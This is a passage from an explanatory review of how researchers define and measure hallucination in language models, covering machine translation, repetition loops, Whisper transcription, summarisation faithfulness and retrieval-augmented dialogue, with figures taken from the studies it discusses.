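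*The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) distinguished hallucinations provoked by altering the source text from "natural" ones, which occur without such changes. It introduced the term "detached hallucination" for a natural hallucination that is fluent but conveys none of the source's meaning.

### Searching ordinary translations

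Natural hallucinations are hard to study because they are rare. In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) searched for them without adding noise to the text or testing on an unfamiliar subject. They trained a German–English model on two thirds of a collection of 5.8 million sentence pairs. They removed badly matched pairs from the remaining third, which left about 1.3 million sentences for the model to translate.

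There were too many translations to read, so the researchers used several automatic detectors to pick out suspicious ones. They took the 250 translations that each detector scored worst, plus a random 250 from roughly the worst 0.4% of its scores. Professional translators then labelled the resulting 3,415 translations.

The labels depend on how detached the translation is from the source. A fully detached hallucination is largely fluent but unrelated to the source. For example, the model translated a German sentence inviting guests to go up to their rooms, open the windows and enjoy the view as "The staff were very friendly and helpful." A strongly detached hallucination keeps a small part of the source. In one case, a complaint about the price of bus and underground tickets in Stockholm became a statement that a hotel is in the centre of Stockholm, near the train station. The scheme also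 includes oscillatory hallucinations, which wrongly repeat words or phrases.

| Translators' label | Number of translations |
|---|---|
| Correct | 2,048 |
| Incorrect, but not a hallucination | 1,073 |
| Fully detached | 118 |
| Strongly detached | 90 |
| Oscillatory | 86 |

Hallucinations made up 294 of the 3,415 translations, or about 9%. Guerreiro and colleagues had picked translations likely to be bad, so this share is not the model's overall hallucination rate. Earlier studies on familiar kinds of text had reported rates of 0.2% to 2%, and they expected their model's rate to be near the bottom of that range. Of the 208 largely fluent hallucinations, 90 preserved something of the source. Earlier definitions would have excluded these 90 because they required a hallucination to have no relation to the source.

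The best detector that needed no human translation was also one of the simplest. It averages the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token it chose:

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\log P(y_k\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{k-1})$$

Here $x$ is the source and $y_1,\dots,y_L$ are the $L$ tokens of the translation. Dividing by $L$ keeps long translations from scoring lower just because of their length. If the model gave every token a probability of 0.5, the score is −0.69, and if it gave every token 0.1, the score is −2.30. Hallucinations tended to have low scores. The wording of the sentence about the friendly staff shows no more doubt than any other, but the model often gives low probabilities to the tokens in such a sentence.

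Several methods that researchers had trusted did badly at detecting hallucinations. One flagged translations in which the model's attention was concentrated on the marker at the end of the source, supposedly a sign that the model was not using the source words. Almost all the flagged translations were correct. COMET-QE, which estimates translation quality without a human translation, found many bad translations but ranked hallucinations no worse than milder errors. COMET, which does use a human translation, performed about as well as the average log-probability, but there is little need for machine translation when a human translation is already available.

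The researchers also tried a threshold from earlier work, which counts a translation as a hallucination if its character-level overlap with a human translation scores below 1%. The threshold flagged two of 1.3 million translations. The translators had found 294 hallucinations in a small sample of the same material, so a study using this definition would have concluded that the model almost never hallucinated.

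Guerreiro and colleagues also tested whether the model would translate better on a second attempt. They took 200 translations with low average log-probability, generated ten alternatives for each by randomly switching off parts of the network, and used COMET-QE to choose the best one. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the hallucination rate fell to about a third of what it had been. Most of these hallucinations seem to have arisen by chance during generation, because a slightly altered copy of the same model could translate the sentence properly. Fully detached hallucinations were the hardest to fix. Only 4 of 44 distinct examples were exact copies of translations in the training data, but the examples contained long stretches of text that were common there.

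"Detached" describes the translation as a reader sees it. Guerreiro and colleagues state that they did not measure whether the model ignored the source while generating it. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* estimated how much each source word contributed to the output and found that a model largely ignored the source when it hallucinated. These hallucinations were provoked, however, and natural ones may arise differently.

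### Why a wrong name does not count

Under this scheme, a wrong name or date is not a hallucination. Guerreiro and colleagues regard it as a failed attempt to translate part of the source, whereas a hallucination shows no such attempt. They also exclude translations that omit part of the source. In an example from Koehn and Knowles, a neural system translated the German for "the police closed in on him" as "police stabbed him". The error is serious, but it counts as an ordinary mistranslation because the translation is still about the police and the same man.

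Ordinary speakers may use the term more broadly. Under the Language Log post, a commenter listed examples of what they considered hallucinations from normal input. One was a Hungarian phrase for 60 decagrams of beef shin, which Google Translate had rendered as "60 dkg beetle bark". Only the ingredient is wrong, so it is hard to call the whole translation detached from its source.

Researchers had a practical reason to separate hallucinations from ordinary translation errors. In the 2022 study, COMET-QE was good at finding ordinary errors but poor at finding hallucinations. A single category for both would have hidden that this widely used quality check missed many of the worst translations. Hallucinations also tended to set off several detectors at once, while most ordinary errors set off only one. Hallucinations are not always more harmful than ordinary errors, though. Guerreiro and colleagues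 acknowledge that mistranslated names are a critical error in commercial systems. A wrong dose in a medical leaflet could also do more damage than an irrelevant sentence about a hotel.

The narrow definition also partly explains why hallucinations in translation seem rare. The translators labelled 1,073 translations as wrong in other ways, more than three times the number of hallucinations. Many summarisation researchers count every contradiction of the source as an intrinsic hallucination, and by that definition some of those translations would be hallucinations too. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues, 2023) suggests another reason, that translation is a more closed task than summarising or answering questions. The source largely fixes what the output should contain, so a model has less room to invent.

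### Many languages, and chat models

Hallucinations are rare mainly in languages with plenty of training data. The 2023 study covered more than 100 translation directions and a family of models that can translate between 100 languages. In some directions, natural hallucination rates were well above 10%, mostly where one language had little training data or the translation was out of English. Some hallucinations in these languages contained toxic text that the researchers traced to the training data.

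The same study also altered source sentences by misspelling words, changing capital letters or inserting common words. With these changes, average hallucination rates were below 0.3% for every model and every group of languages. Comparing this with the 73% from 2018 doesn't mean much, because the tests are so different. The 2023 study used only the best fifth of the sentences that all the models translated acceptably.

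The models included a March 2023 version of ChatGPT. It had not learned from paired translations as the other models had, and its hallucinations were different. Most were translations into the wrong language, translations that continued past the end of the source, or failures to translate at all. The researchers still called them hallucinations, although "detached from the source" describes some of them poorly. A correct translation into the wrong language conveys everything in the source, and a chat model that answers a question it should have translated, as in the earlier example about the capital of France, is not detached from the source either.

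A definition of hallucination for translation by a chat model therefore has to cover the instruction as well as the source sentence. The narrower sense survives in speech recognition research, such as the 2025 study that does not count repetitive strings as hallucinations.

Of the six test outputs, only (a), which turns a sentence about a ferry into one about a budget, is clearly a detached hallucination. That output alone is not enough to apply the 2018 test, which requires a good translation of the original sentence and a bad one of an altered version. Output (b), which repeats "the ferry leaves", still conveys part of the source, and Guerreiro and colleagues would label it oscillatory.

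The other four are not translations, so the definition applies only by analogy. The summary in (c) follows its article closely and adds one true date, so it is far from detached from its source. The chatbot in (d) and (e) has no source document, so the false birthday and the admission of ignorance both fall outside the definition. The missing penicillin allergy in (f) resembles an incomplete translation, which Guerreiro and colleagues class as an ordinary error.

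## Degeneration: repetition and incoherence under the same name

A translation that repeats "the ferry leaves" until it reaches its length limit has little in common with a fluent sentence about a budget. Holtzman and colleagues, who studied open-ended text, used a separate word, degeneration, for output that is "bland, incoherent, or gets stuck in repetitive loops". A judge can usually identify degeneration by reading the output alone, because the definition doesn't involve a source or the facts.

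### How a model gets stuck

In one example, Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Under beam search, which favours probable continuations, the model began a sentence about a scientific study and then kept repeating the name of the National Autonomous University of Mexico.

A feedback loop causes the repetition, because the probability of each new token depends partly on the model's own earlier output. Holtzman and colleagues found that a phrase becomes more probable each time it is repeated. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, even randomly chosen ones.

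Suppose that a phrase has a 30% chance of appearing again after one copy, 60% after two and 90% after three, and that every other continuation is less likely. A rule that always picks the most likely continuation will repeat the phrase indefinitely. Sampling according to these probabilities would produce three more copies in a row only about 16% of the time (0.3 × 0.6 × 0.9).

Researchers disagree about the deeper cause. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) points out that decoding that always picks the most likely next word favours sentences that were probable to begin with, which are the easiest to repeat. In *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023), Li, Lan and colleagues found a strong correlation between degeneration and repetition in the training data, and greatly reduced the problem by making the model attend less to repeated words during training.

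Holtzman and colleagues generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each of several decoding rules. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with at least three copies of the same phrase.

| Source of the text | Repetitive passages |
|---|---|
| Likeliest token every time (greedy) | 73.66% |
| Beam search | 28.94% |
| Random draw from all tokens | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling | 0.36% |
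| Human writers | 0.28% |

The model assigned high probabilities to its text even as it looped. The geometric mean was about 67% per token for text produced by greedy decoding, compared with 8% for human text. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that good writing is rarely the most probable because people avoid stating the obvious.

Drawing at random from all the tokens stops the loops but causes the incoherent kind of degeneration. In the unicorn story, it produced creatures called "Bolivian Cavalleros" and a nonsensical quotation. This happens because thousands of tokens are each very unlikely but together have a noticeable probability. If they add up to 4% at every step, the model will pick one about eight times in a 200-token passage, and each odd choice becomes part of the text it continues from.

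Nucleus sampling, the remedy that Holtzman and colleagues proposed, removes these unlikely tokens before the draw. It keeps the smallest set of tokens $V^{(p)}$ whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen value $p$:

$$\sum_{x\in V^{(p)}}P(x\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\ \ge\ p$$

If the three likeliest tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.16, and $p$ is 0.95, the program keeps only those three and draws among them. The researchers used statistical measures and human ratings to judge how closely the results resembled human text. A fluent but entirely invented news story could therefore count as a success.

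### Loops as a kind of translation hallucination

Repetitive output came to be called "hallucination" partly through machine translation. The 2018 test had already detected some, and in 2021 Raunak and colleagues gave it a separate category. For them, a translation of an unaltered source had to be severely inadequate, "fluent or otherwise", to count as a natural hallucination. Their categories included detached hallucinations and oscillatory ones, which are inadequate translations with repeating sequences of words. They left out translations that stop too early and copies of the source, both of which the 2018 researchers had discussed as hallucinations.

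Their example of an oscillatory hallucination is also unrelated to its source. The German sentence says that production reached 30 million pizzas in 1995. The output begins "the us, for example, has been in the past two decades" and keeps repeating "has been in the". Later users of the label still required repetition but did not always require a complete break with the source, so "the ferry leaves the ferry leaves" can qualify.

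Raunak and colleagues suspected that different faults in the training data caused the two types. To test this, they trained one model on 160,000 German–English sentence pairs and four more on the same pairs plus about 21,000 wrong ones, with a different pattern of wrong pairs for each. They then had all five models translate the same 21 German sentences and checked the results by hand. One sentence describes an unpleasant situation that the speaker wants to avoid in future.

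| Wrong pairs added | Oscillatory | Copied from training data | Output for the example sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 21 | 0 of 21 | An accurate translation |
| 21,000 sources, each with a different unrelated translation | 0 of 21 | 0 of 21 | "the us, in particular, is not alone" |
| 21,000 sources sharing 21 unrelated translations | 1 of 21 | 8 of 21 | "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this" |
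| 21 sources, each with 1,000 unrelated translations | 16 of 21 | 0 of 21 | A sentence that repeats "has been in the past" |
| 21 wrong pairs, each repeated 1,000 times | Not reported | Not reported | "that is what she said" |

When many source sentences shared one wrong translation, the model sometimes reproduced that translation word for word. When one source sentence had a thousand wrong translations, the model mostly produced loops. In the English–German direction, the same pattern of wrong pairs led to loops in 10 of 21 cases. The researchers suggest that training on many translations of the same input destabilizes the part of the model that writes the translation, but they did not test this explanation.

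The comparison is not quite even, because the model that looped most was trained on those 21 German sentences, always with wrong translations, while the model that copied was not trained on them. On ordinary test sentences, the looping model scored 34.0 on BLEU and the model without added errors scored 33.7, so BLEU again did not reveal the fault.

A separate experiment linked memorisation to the hallucinations that appear when someone alters the source. The researchers inserted common words at the start of the 100 training sentences that the model had memorised most strongly and of 100 others. They provoked a hallucination for 51 of the memorised sentences and one of the others.

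A correct translation can be repetitive if its source is, as in the strongly memorised pair "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam" and "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble". The automatic detector that Raunak and colleagues built therefore flags a translation only if its most repeated four-word sequence occurs at least two more times than the most repeated one in the source. A flagged translation counted as a hallucination only if it was also among the 1% least similar in meaning to their sources.

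This second condition ruled out nearly all the loops. Across four sets of a million translations each, the detector flagged 315 for excess repetition, and only two were also in the least similar 1%. The similarity program may judge loops badly, but the result suggests that many of them keep some connection to the source. By the researchers' definition, a looping translation is a hallucination only if it is also severely inadequate.

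### "Nonsensical or unfaithful"

The second route was a survey by Ji and colleagues that many researchers cite for its general definition of hallucination. In their introduction, they present degeneration and hallucination as separate discoveries. They describe degeneration in Holtzman and colleagues' terms, then say that, at the same time, researchers had found models producing text that was nonsensical or unfaithful to its source and had started calling that hallucination.

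The word "nonsensical" blurs this distinction. Incoherent text is one kind of degeneration, and most people would call a long enough loop nonsense. A reader who takes only the definition from the survey could therefore call both hallucination. Elsewhere the survey uses the term more narrowly. It treats faithfulness as the opposite of hallucination and describes hallucinated text as fluent, which loops rarely are.

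Output (b), the translation that repeats "the ferry leaves", may or may not count as a hallucination, depending on which part of the survey a judge uses. It meets the definition because it is nonsensical. But the ferry does leave, so the translation neither contradicts the source nor adds to it. It omits the departure time, and the definition does not specify whether an omission makes a text unfaithful.

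Language models sometimes reproduce private details from their training data, such as a real person's email address or phone number. In their survey, Ji and colleagues also count this as hallucination, because the details are not in the source input. Yet the output is coherent, and it does harm because it is correct. It is also unclear what source the output should be faithful to when a model is continuing a text. Under the definition that Kalai and colleagues mention, a memorised phone number is not a hallucination, because it is grounded in the training data.

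### Loops and invented sentences in speech recognition

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) applied the survey's definition of hallucination to Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. The recordings came from AphasiaBank, a collection of interviews with a control group and with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers divided nearly 40 hours of speech from 437 people into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each.

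The researchers ran every segment through Whisper in April 2023 and again in May, expecting invented text to change between runs while correctly transcribed words stayed the same. Software picked out the segments whose two transcripts differed by several tokens and were longer than the true transcript, and the researchers checked those by hand. In one segment the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". After a roughly correct sentence, the April transcript added "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter", while the May transcript added an instruction about egg wash.

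The researchers confirmed hallucinations in 187 segments, or 1.4%. Some segments produced one in only one of the two runs, so the rate per transcript was lower, at 312 out of 26,280, or about 1.2%. Of those 312, 38% contained something the researchers considered harmful, such as invented violence, a made-up name or health condition, or a phrase like "Thank you for watching!" that implied a different speaker.

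The hallucination rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the control group. Pauses may explain part of the difference, because on average 41% of a segment from a speaker with aphasia contained no detectable speech, compared with 15% in the control group. Hallucinations were more common in segments with a larger share of silence or background noise.

By December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, it still hallucinated on only 12 of the 187 segments. Systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies produced no hallucinations on the same segments. The comparison favours Whisper's competitors because the researchers had chosen the segments because Whisper had failed on them, and did not search for failures by the other systems.

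Koenecke and colleagues counted loops as hallucinations too, and called them a common trait. They acknowledged that a loop can preserve the speaker's meaning. One speaker described Cinderella arriving at the ball in the prettiest of dresses. Whisper transcribed this almost perfectly, then added "And that's how she turns up at the ball" and mentioned the dress again. The researchers searched for extra text that changed between runs, which could find both loops and inventions, so the 1.4% figure covers both. The search would miss either kind if Whisper produced the same text both times.

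Their own reason for studying hallucinations separately from ordinary errors suggests that loops should not count as hallucinations. They argue that a reader can easily see that "orchestra violence" should be "orchestra violins", whereas an invented quotation can permanently change the reader's impression of the speaker. Most loops are at least as easy to recognise as the "orchestra violence" error.

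*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced Whisper, lists "repeat loops" and "complete hallucination" as different problems and uses the second term for a transcript entirely unrelated to the audio. *WhisperX* (2023), a paper by other developers on a system for transcribing long recordings, discusses both problems under one heading but measures them separately, using inserted words for hallucination and duplicated five-word sequences for repetition.

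*Distil-Whisper* (2023) describes a smaller version of Whisper and reports, under the heading "Robustness to Hallucinations", that it made 1.3 times fewer repetition errors than the original. Its rate of inserted words was also 1.2 percentage points lower, and the paper concludes that it hallucinated less. Fewer repetitions alone would not show that the model invented fewer sentences.

Recent studies often avoid the problem by testing Whisper on audio that contains no speech. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) uses a separate term, "looping", for when Whisper incorrectly repeats text it has already recognised. Without speech, there is no correct text to repeat, so *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) counts any text as hallucinated. It cites an earlier finding that one version of Whisper produced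 text for 40.3% of non-speech inputs, often in the form of repeated acknowledgements.

Repetition is thus counted as hallucination again, although not every definition clearly includes it. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) describes hallucination as text unrelated to the audio, which would cover "okay okay okay" over the sound of traffic. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues require a "coherent" transcription, which might exclude such repetition. They cut the large Whisper model's hallucination rate on non-speech audio from 86.9% to 27.3% by adjusting its internal activity. That result does not show whether their method would prevent a loop like the one about Cinderella, which began with real speech.

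Press coverage gave the public a narrower idea of the problem. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2024) described Whisper as prone to making up chunks of text or entire sentences. Someone who knows the word from such reports would probably not expect a hallucination rate to include a sentence that the speaker said once and the system transcribed twice.

### The case for one category

Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) argue in *From Loops to Oops* that repetition and false statements are related, because a model falls back on both when it lacks the knowledge to continue. They also describe an intermediate behaviour, which they call degenerate text, in which the model repeats a pattern with small changes. Holtzman and colleagues define the term more broadly.

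To create uncertainty, they asked models for more facts than exist. In one prompt, they introduced a list of 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have five. The main test had 95 such questions. The researchers labelled each answer as correct or false the first time it appeared, and as a repetition after that.

They compared eight sizes of Pythia model, all trained on the same data. Small models mostly repeated themselves, while larger ones gave more correct answers and more false ones. Longer training had a similar effect, and additional training to follow instructions usually did too. When asked about people who do not exist, such as an invented comic artist, Pythia models with under a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) gave made-up answers about 15% of the time, and larger ones did so over 30% of the time.

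The same order appeared within individual lists. A model usually gave correct answers first, then false ones, then repetitions. The labelling partly explains this, because the first item on a list can't be a repetition. But it doesn't explain why false answers tended to come before repetitions, or why the balance changed with model size.

These results are a good reason to study the two failures together, but adding them into one total would hide the shift from repetition to false answers that Ivgi and colleagues found. In a version of the test that did not ask for 25 answers, repetitions fell from 16.4 to 9.7 as the Pythia models grew, while false answers rose from 2.9 to 6.2. A combined count would have fallen from 19.3 to 15.9, which looks like an improvement even though false answers more than doubled.

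Ivgi and colleagues tested only facts that the models had to recall. They acknowledge that they did not study faithfulness to a supplied text, so their explanation may not apply to loops in translation or transcription, where the input contains the necessary information.

### Grounded loops, and different signs and remedies

A model stuck in a loop can repeat correct information. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) further trained a general-purpose model on financial writing. After 1,000 examples, an automatic check found invented currency amounts in 82.5% of its financial summaries. One source passage gave only a 142% rise in data-centre revenue, but the model's summary gave revenue of 1.3 billion dollars and growth of 13%.

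When Li and Liu used 3,500 examples of the same kind, the rate fell to 64.6%, but the model began to loop. On all 27 artificial test passages they checked for looping, it repeated one sentence pattern until it ran out of space. Most of the repeated content, including the figures, came from the passage. Li and Liu concluded that looping was "orthogonal" to hallucination, meaning a separate problem.

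They also warn that some of the apparent improvement was false. Looping lowered the measured hallucination rate because a model that repeats one sentence for its whole answer has no room left to invent a figure. The evidence that the loops were grounded comes from reading a small sample, and Li and Liu do not report what share of the repeated statements was accurate.

The two failures also show different signs. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, sampled ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts from three language models. A rule that checked only whether a response had reached the length limit identified loops almost perfectly. This is partly true by definition, because they counted only loops that continued to the limit. But checking length could not reveal a wrong birthday in a one-line answer.

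The model's confidence can also differ between kinds of hallucination. The hallucinated translations that Guerreiro and colleagues studied tended to contain tokens to which the model gave low probabilities, whereas models generate loops with high confidence. A detector that treats low confidence as a warning would tend to miss loops, so De Negri and colleagues had to reverse the usual measures of uncertainty to detect them.

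This does not refute Ivgi and colleagues, who mean uncertainty about the facts rather than about the next token. They note that once a model starts repeating itself, it may assign high probabilities to the repeated tokens even though it lacks the relevant knowledge. Even so, failures with the same cause can have different warning signs.

Remedies for one failure can make the other worse. Ivgi and colleagues found that random sampling reduced repetition but increased false answers. This included nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues had proposed against degeneration. Another common remedy is a repetition penalty, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared. Li and Liu recommend one for their looping model.

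In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) applied a strong penalty on repetition to a model from Google's Gemma 4 family while it was writing computer code. Correct code in the programming language Rust often repeats the command "writeln!". After the penalty made that command less likely, the model produced "writable!", which does not exist. In 22 of 30 attempts at one task, the code got steadily worse until it reached the length limit. A milder penalty did not cause this problem in their tests.

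They also changed small parts of the models directly. On new prompts and random seeds, this reduced the number of loops from 46 to 12 in 384 attempts, but it could not supply missing knowledge. When the larger models were allowed longer outputs, many of the remaining failures were long cycles of self-correction about facts the models could not recall, which fits the idea that uncertainty causes some loops.

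Other developers already measure degeneration separately. In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) developed models that read text from scanned pages. They count an output as degenerate if it reaches the length limit and contains repeated sequences. Their main concern is that a looping request occupies a processor for much longer and slows down other users' requests. They trained their models to prefer good transcriptions to looping ones, and in the best case the degeneration rate fell by 87.6%, from eight pages to one on their 496-page test.

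Counting repetitions and hallucinations separately still requires a rule for outputs that are both repetitive and false. When Lazaridis and colleagues asked a small Gemma 4 model for the 88 constellations, it gave 47 mostly correct entries and then wrote "Volans" for the remaining 41. Volans is a real constellation, but the list presents it as 41 different ones. Under Ivgi and colleagues' rule, the first "Volans" would be correct and the other 40 repetitions, so none of the 41 would count as a hallucination.

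## Unfaithful to the source, or false about the world

A reader can recognise repeated text from the output alone, but needs a reference to recognise an invented detail. Researchers who generated text from tables and articles used the input as that reference. Others then applied the word "hallucination" to chat systems, where there is often no source document to check the output against.

### Reports written from tables

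Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017), in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, trained neural systems to write reports of basketball games from tables of statistics. Each game had an average of 628 table entries, each giving a player or team, a type of statistic and its value, such as Russell Westbrook, points, 50.

To check a report against its table, a second program paired names and values from the same sentence and predicted which statistic each pair expressed. The main accuracy score was the percentage of these facts that also appeared in the table.

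| Source of the report | Extracted facts found in the table | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 91.8% | – |
| Template with blanks to fill in | 99.4% | 6.9 |
| Least accurate neural system | 47.0% | 10.2 |
| Most accurate neural system | 71.1% | 14.5 |

BLEU, which measures overlap with the human report, ranked the template last, although it was by far the most accurate of the automatic systems.

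Wiseman and colleagues used "hallucinates" for a phrase that was probably likely according to the language model, but was incorrect and had no support in the table. The generated report had the Utah Jazz beating the Houston Rockets in Salt Lake City, then described the Rockets as securing the victory "in front of their home crowd". The researchers called swapped win–loss records a copying mistake instead. Because the home crowd was both false and unsupported, the example doesn't show which of the two makes something a hallucination.

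### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, defined a hallucination as any part of a summary that the source article does not support, whether or not it is true. Paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the article do not count.

They distinguished two types by where the material comes from. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the article. For example, one model summarised an article about the London mayoral race and called Sadiq Khan, a candidate, a "former London mayor". An extrinsic hallucination adds material that is not in the article. Another model called the candidate Zac Goldsmith "Nigel Goldsmith", although the name Nigel does not appear in the article.

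Later researchers, including Ji and colleagues, usually define an intrinsic hallucination as one that contradicts the source, which changes how some errors are classified. Maynez and colleagues call the claim that Khan had been mayor intrinsic because both Khan and the office of mayor appear in the London article. By the later definition the claim is extrinsic, because the article does not establish whether he had ever been mayor.

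To avoid this complication, suppose an accurate article reads, "Staff at the Eiffel Tower went on strike on Monday over pay. The tower is closed and will reopen on Thursday."

| Summary | Judged against the article | Judged against the facts | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strike has closed the Eiffel Tower until Saturday. | Contradicted | False | Intrinsic |
| A strike has closed the Eiffel Tower, which opened in 1889. | Date unsupported | True | Extrinsic |
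| A strike has closed the Eiffel Tower, which opened in 1925. | Date unsupported | False | Extrinsic |

All three summaries contain a hallucination when judged against the article, but only two do when judged against the facts. An intrinsic hallucination can also be true, as when the article contains an error and the summary gives the correct fact instead.

### How many additions were true

Maynez and colleagues tested four summarisation models on 500 BBC articles and also evaluated the BBC journalists' own one-sentence summaries. Three trained annotators read each of the 2,500 summaries, marked every unsupported stretch of text and labelled it intrinsic or extrinsic. A summary counted towards a type only if all three had given that label to at least one of the same words.

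The annotators marked repetition and incoherence separately. Both correlated only weakly with faithfulness (0.064 and 0.067), which is further evidence against counting degeneration and hallucination together.

Annotators then used the article, Wikipedia and Google Search to judge whether each model summary with hallucinations was true. The last column below gives the share of all summaries that had an extrinsic hallucination and that all three annotators judged true.

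| Writer | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either type | Extrinsic and true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% | 2.2% |
| TConvS2S | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% | 5.0% |
| TranS2S | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% | 3.4% |
| BertS2S | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% | 6.6% |
| Journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% | Not checked |

Across the four models, only about 6% of the summaries with extrinsic hallucinations were true. BertS2S had the highest share, at about 10%, which Maynez and colleagues attribute to the large amount of general text it had learned from before it was trained to summarise.

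These figures probably understate how often an added detail was right, because the annotators judged each summary as a whole. One model correctly added that the London election was in 2016, but the same summary named a "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin", who does not exist. Maynez and colleagues therefore classed the whole summary as not factual. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) avoids this problem by separately labelling each entity, such as a person or place. An unsupported entity can then count as a "factual" hallucination even if another in the same sentence is false.

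By this definition, even the journalists hallucinated in 76.9% of their summaries, more often than BertS2S. In this dataset, the "summary" is the article's introductory sentence and the "source" is the rest of the article. A journalist who gives a full name or a date in the introduction may not repeat it later, so the source doesn't support it. The journalists could also produce intrinsic hallucinations by writing "President Obama" above an article that mentions both Obama and the presidency but never connects them. Maynez and colleagues assumed that the journalists' summaries were true and did not check them.

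The models had learned from more than 200,000 pairs of this kind, so some of their additions may reflect patterns in the training examples. That does not excuse the falsehoods, but it means that a high rate of unsupported content is not enough to show that a summary is bad. Maynez and colleagues argued that hallucinations are acceptable if they improve a summary and it remains factual, though they acknowledged that researchers had no consensus on this.

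Measures of faithfulness are also less accurate when used to measure truth. The best automatic measure in the study used a program that judges whether one text follows from another. Its scores had a correlation of 0.431 with the annotators' judgements of faithfulness, but only 0.264 with their judgements of truth.

### Conversation without a document

In an ordinary conversation there may be no article to check a reply against. Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021), in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, describe the "well known 'hallucination' problem" as models generating plausible statements that are factually incorrect. This changes the standard from faithfulness to the source to accuracy about the world. They cite Maynez and colleagues for the description, although the 2020 definition also covers true statements that the source doesn't support.

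Their opening example is GPT-3's answer to a request for information about Kyunghyun Cho, a machine learning researcher. The answer included the claim that Cho was a former Go champion. Cho told the researchers which of the statements were false.

Shuster and colleagues tried to reduce such errors by giving the model something to read, a method that had already worked for answering questions. It has three steps:

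1. A search component compares the conversation so far with passages from Wikipedia and selects the most relevant ones, for example five.
2. The system adds these passages to the conversation.
3. The language model writes its reply with both in front of it.

They tested the method on Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of conversations in which one of the two people could consult Wikipedia. Since the collection records which passage that person used, the researchers could measure how many words a model's reply shared with it. They called this measure Knowledge F1. If $p$ is the share of the reply's words that occur in the passage, and $r$ is the share of the passage's words that occur in the reply, then

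$$\text{Knowledge F1}=\frac{2pr}{p+r}$$

If a ten-word reply shares four words with a twenty-word passage, $p=0.4$ and $r=0.2$, so the score is 0.27, or 27 on the researchers' 0–100 scale. On topics absent from the training conversations, the BART model scored 15.0 without retrieval and 27.8 with one version of retrieval. Ordinary F1, which compares the reply with what the person said, rose only from 18.7 to 20.4.

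Knowledge F1 still measures similarity to a source. A reply with the wrong year of birth can share nearly as many words with the passage as a correct one. To measure hallucination itself, the researchers asked colleagues in their laboratory, "Is some of the model output factually incorrect?" The annotators could see the passage the person had used and one that the model had retrieved, and could mark a reply as unclear.

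| System | Some correct knowledge | Some hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| BART without retrieval | 34.1% | 68.2% |
| FiD-RAG, 5 passages | 96.1% | 7.9% |
| FiD-RAG, 25 passages | 81.4% | 19.8% |
| RAG-Token, 5 passages | 93.2% | 17.0% |
| RAG-Token, 25 passages | 88.7% | 21.5% |

Every version with retrieval had a hallucination rate between 7.9% and 21.5%, far below that of BART alone. But both systems in the table hallucinated more with 25 retrieved passages than with five, perhaps because they combined facts from different passages. A reply with one correct fact and one false one counted in both columns.

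A system that retrieves documents has a source again, so its reply can be faithful to that source but false about the world. In a conversation about the footballer Thierry Henry, one system replied that he was the current manager of Monaco. He had already left the job, but Shuster and colleagues noted that he still held it when they collected their copy of Wikipedia. Here "the world" meant that dated copy, much like the bounded reference world that Liu and colleagues later recommended.

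### Two kinds of hallucination, or two different problems

Huang and colleagues kept both references and gave each its own category. They argued that the older types suited systems built for one task, whereas chat models serve many purposes and mostly go wrong on facts. Their survey divides hallucination as follows:

- **Factuality hallucination** departs from facts about the world. It may contradict them, as when a model credits Thomas Edison with the first practical telephone. It may also be a fabrication, such as the claim that building the Eiffel Tower drove the "Parisian tiger" to extinction.
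- **Faithfulness hallucination** departs from the user's instruction, from the supplied context or from the rest of the output. One example summary says that the Nile rises in mountain ranges, while the supplied text says the Great Lakes region. In another example, a model correctly reaches $2x=8$ and then concludes that $x=3$.

The categories can overlap. The answer $x=3$ contradicts the line before it, but it is also mathematically false.

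In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) object to calling factual errors hallucinations. They treat factuality as a separate problem and define hallucination as inconsistency with the model's training data or the user's input. They keep the older labels "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but change their meaning. An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input, while an extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the training data, and the input neither supports nor refutes it.

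Their examples, from December 2024, concern the Summer Olympics. The most recent Games had been in Paris that year.

| Situation | Model's answer | True? | Hallucination? |
|---|---|---|---|
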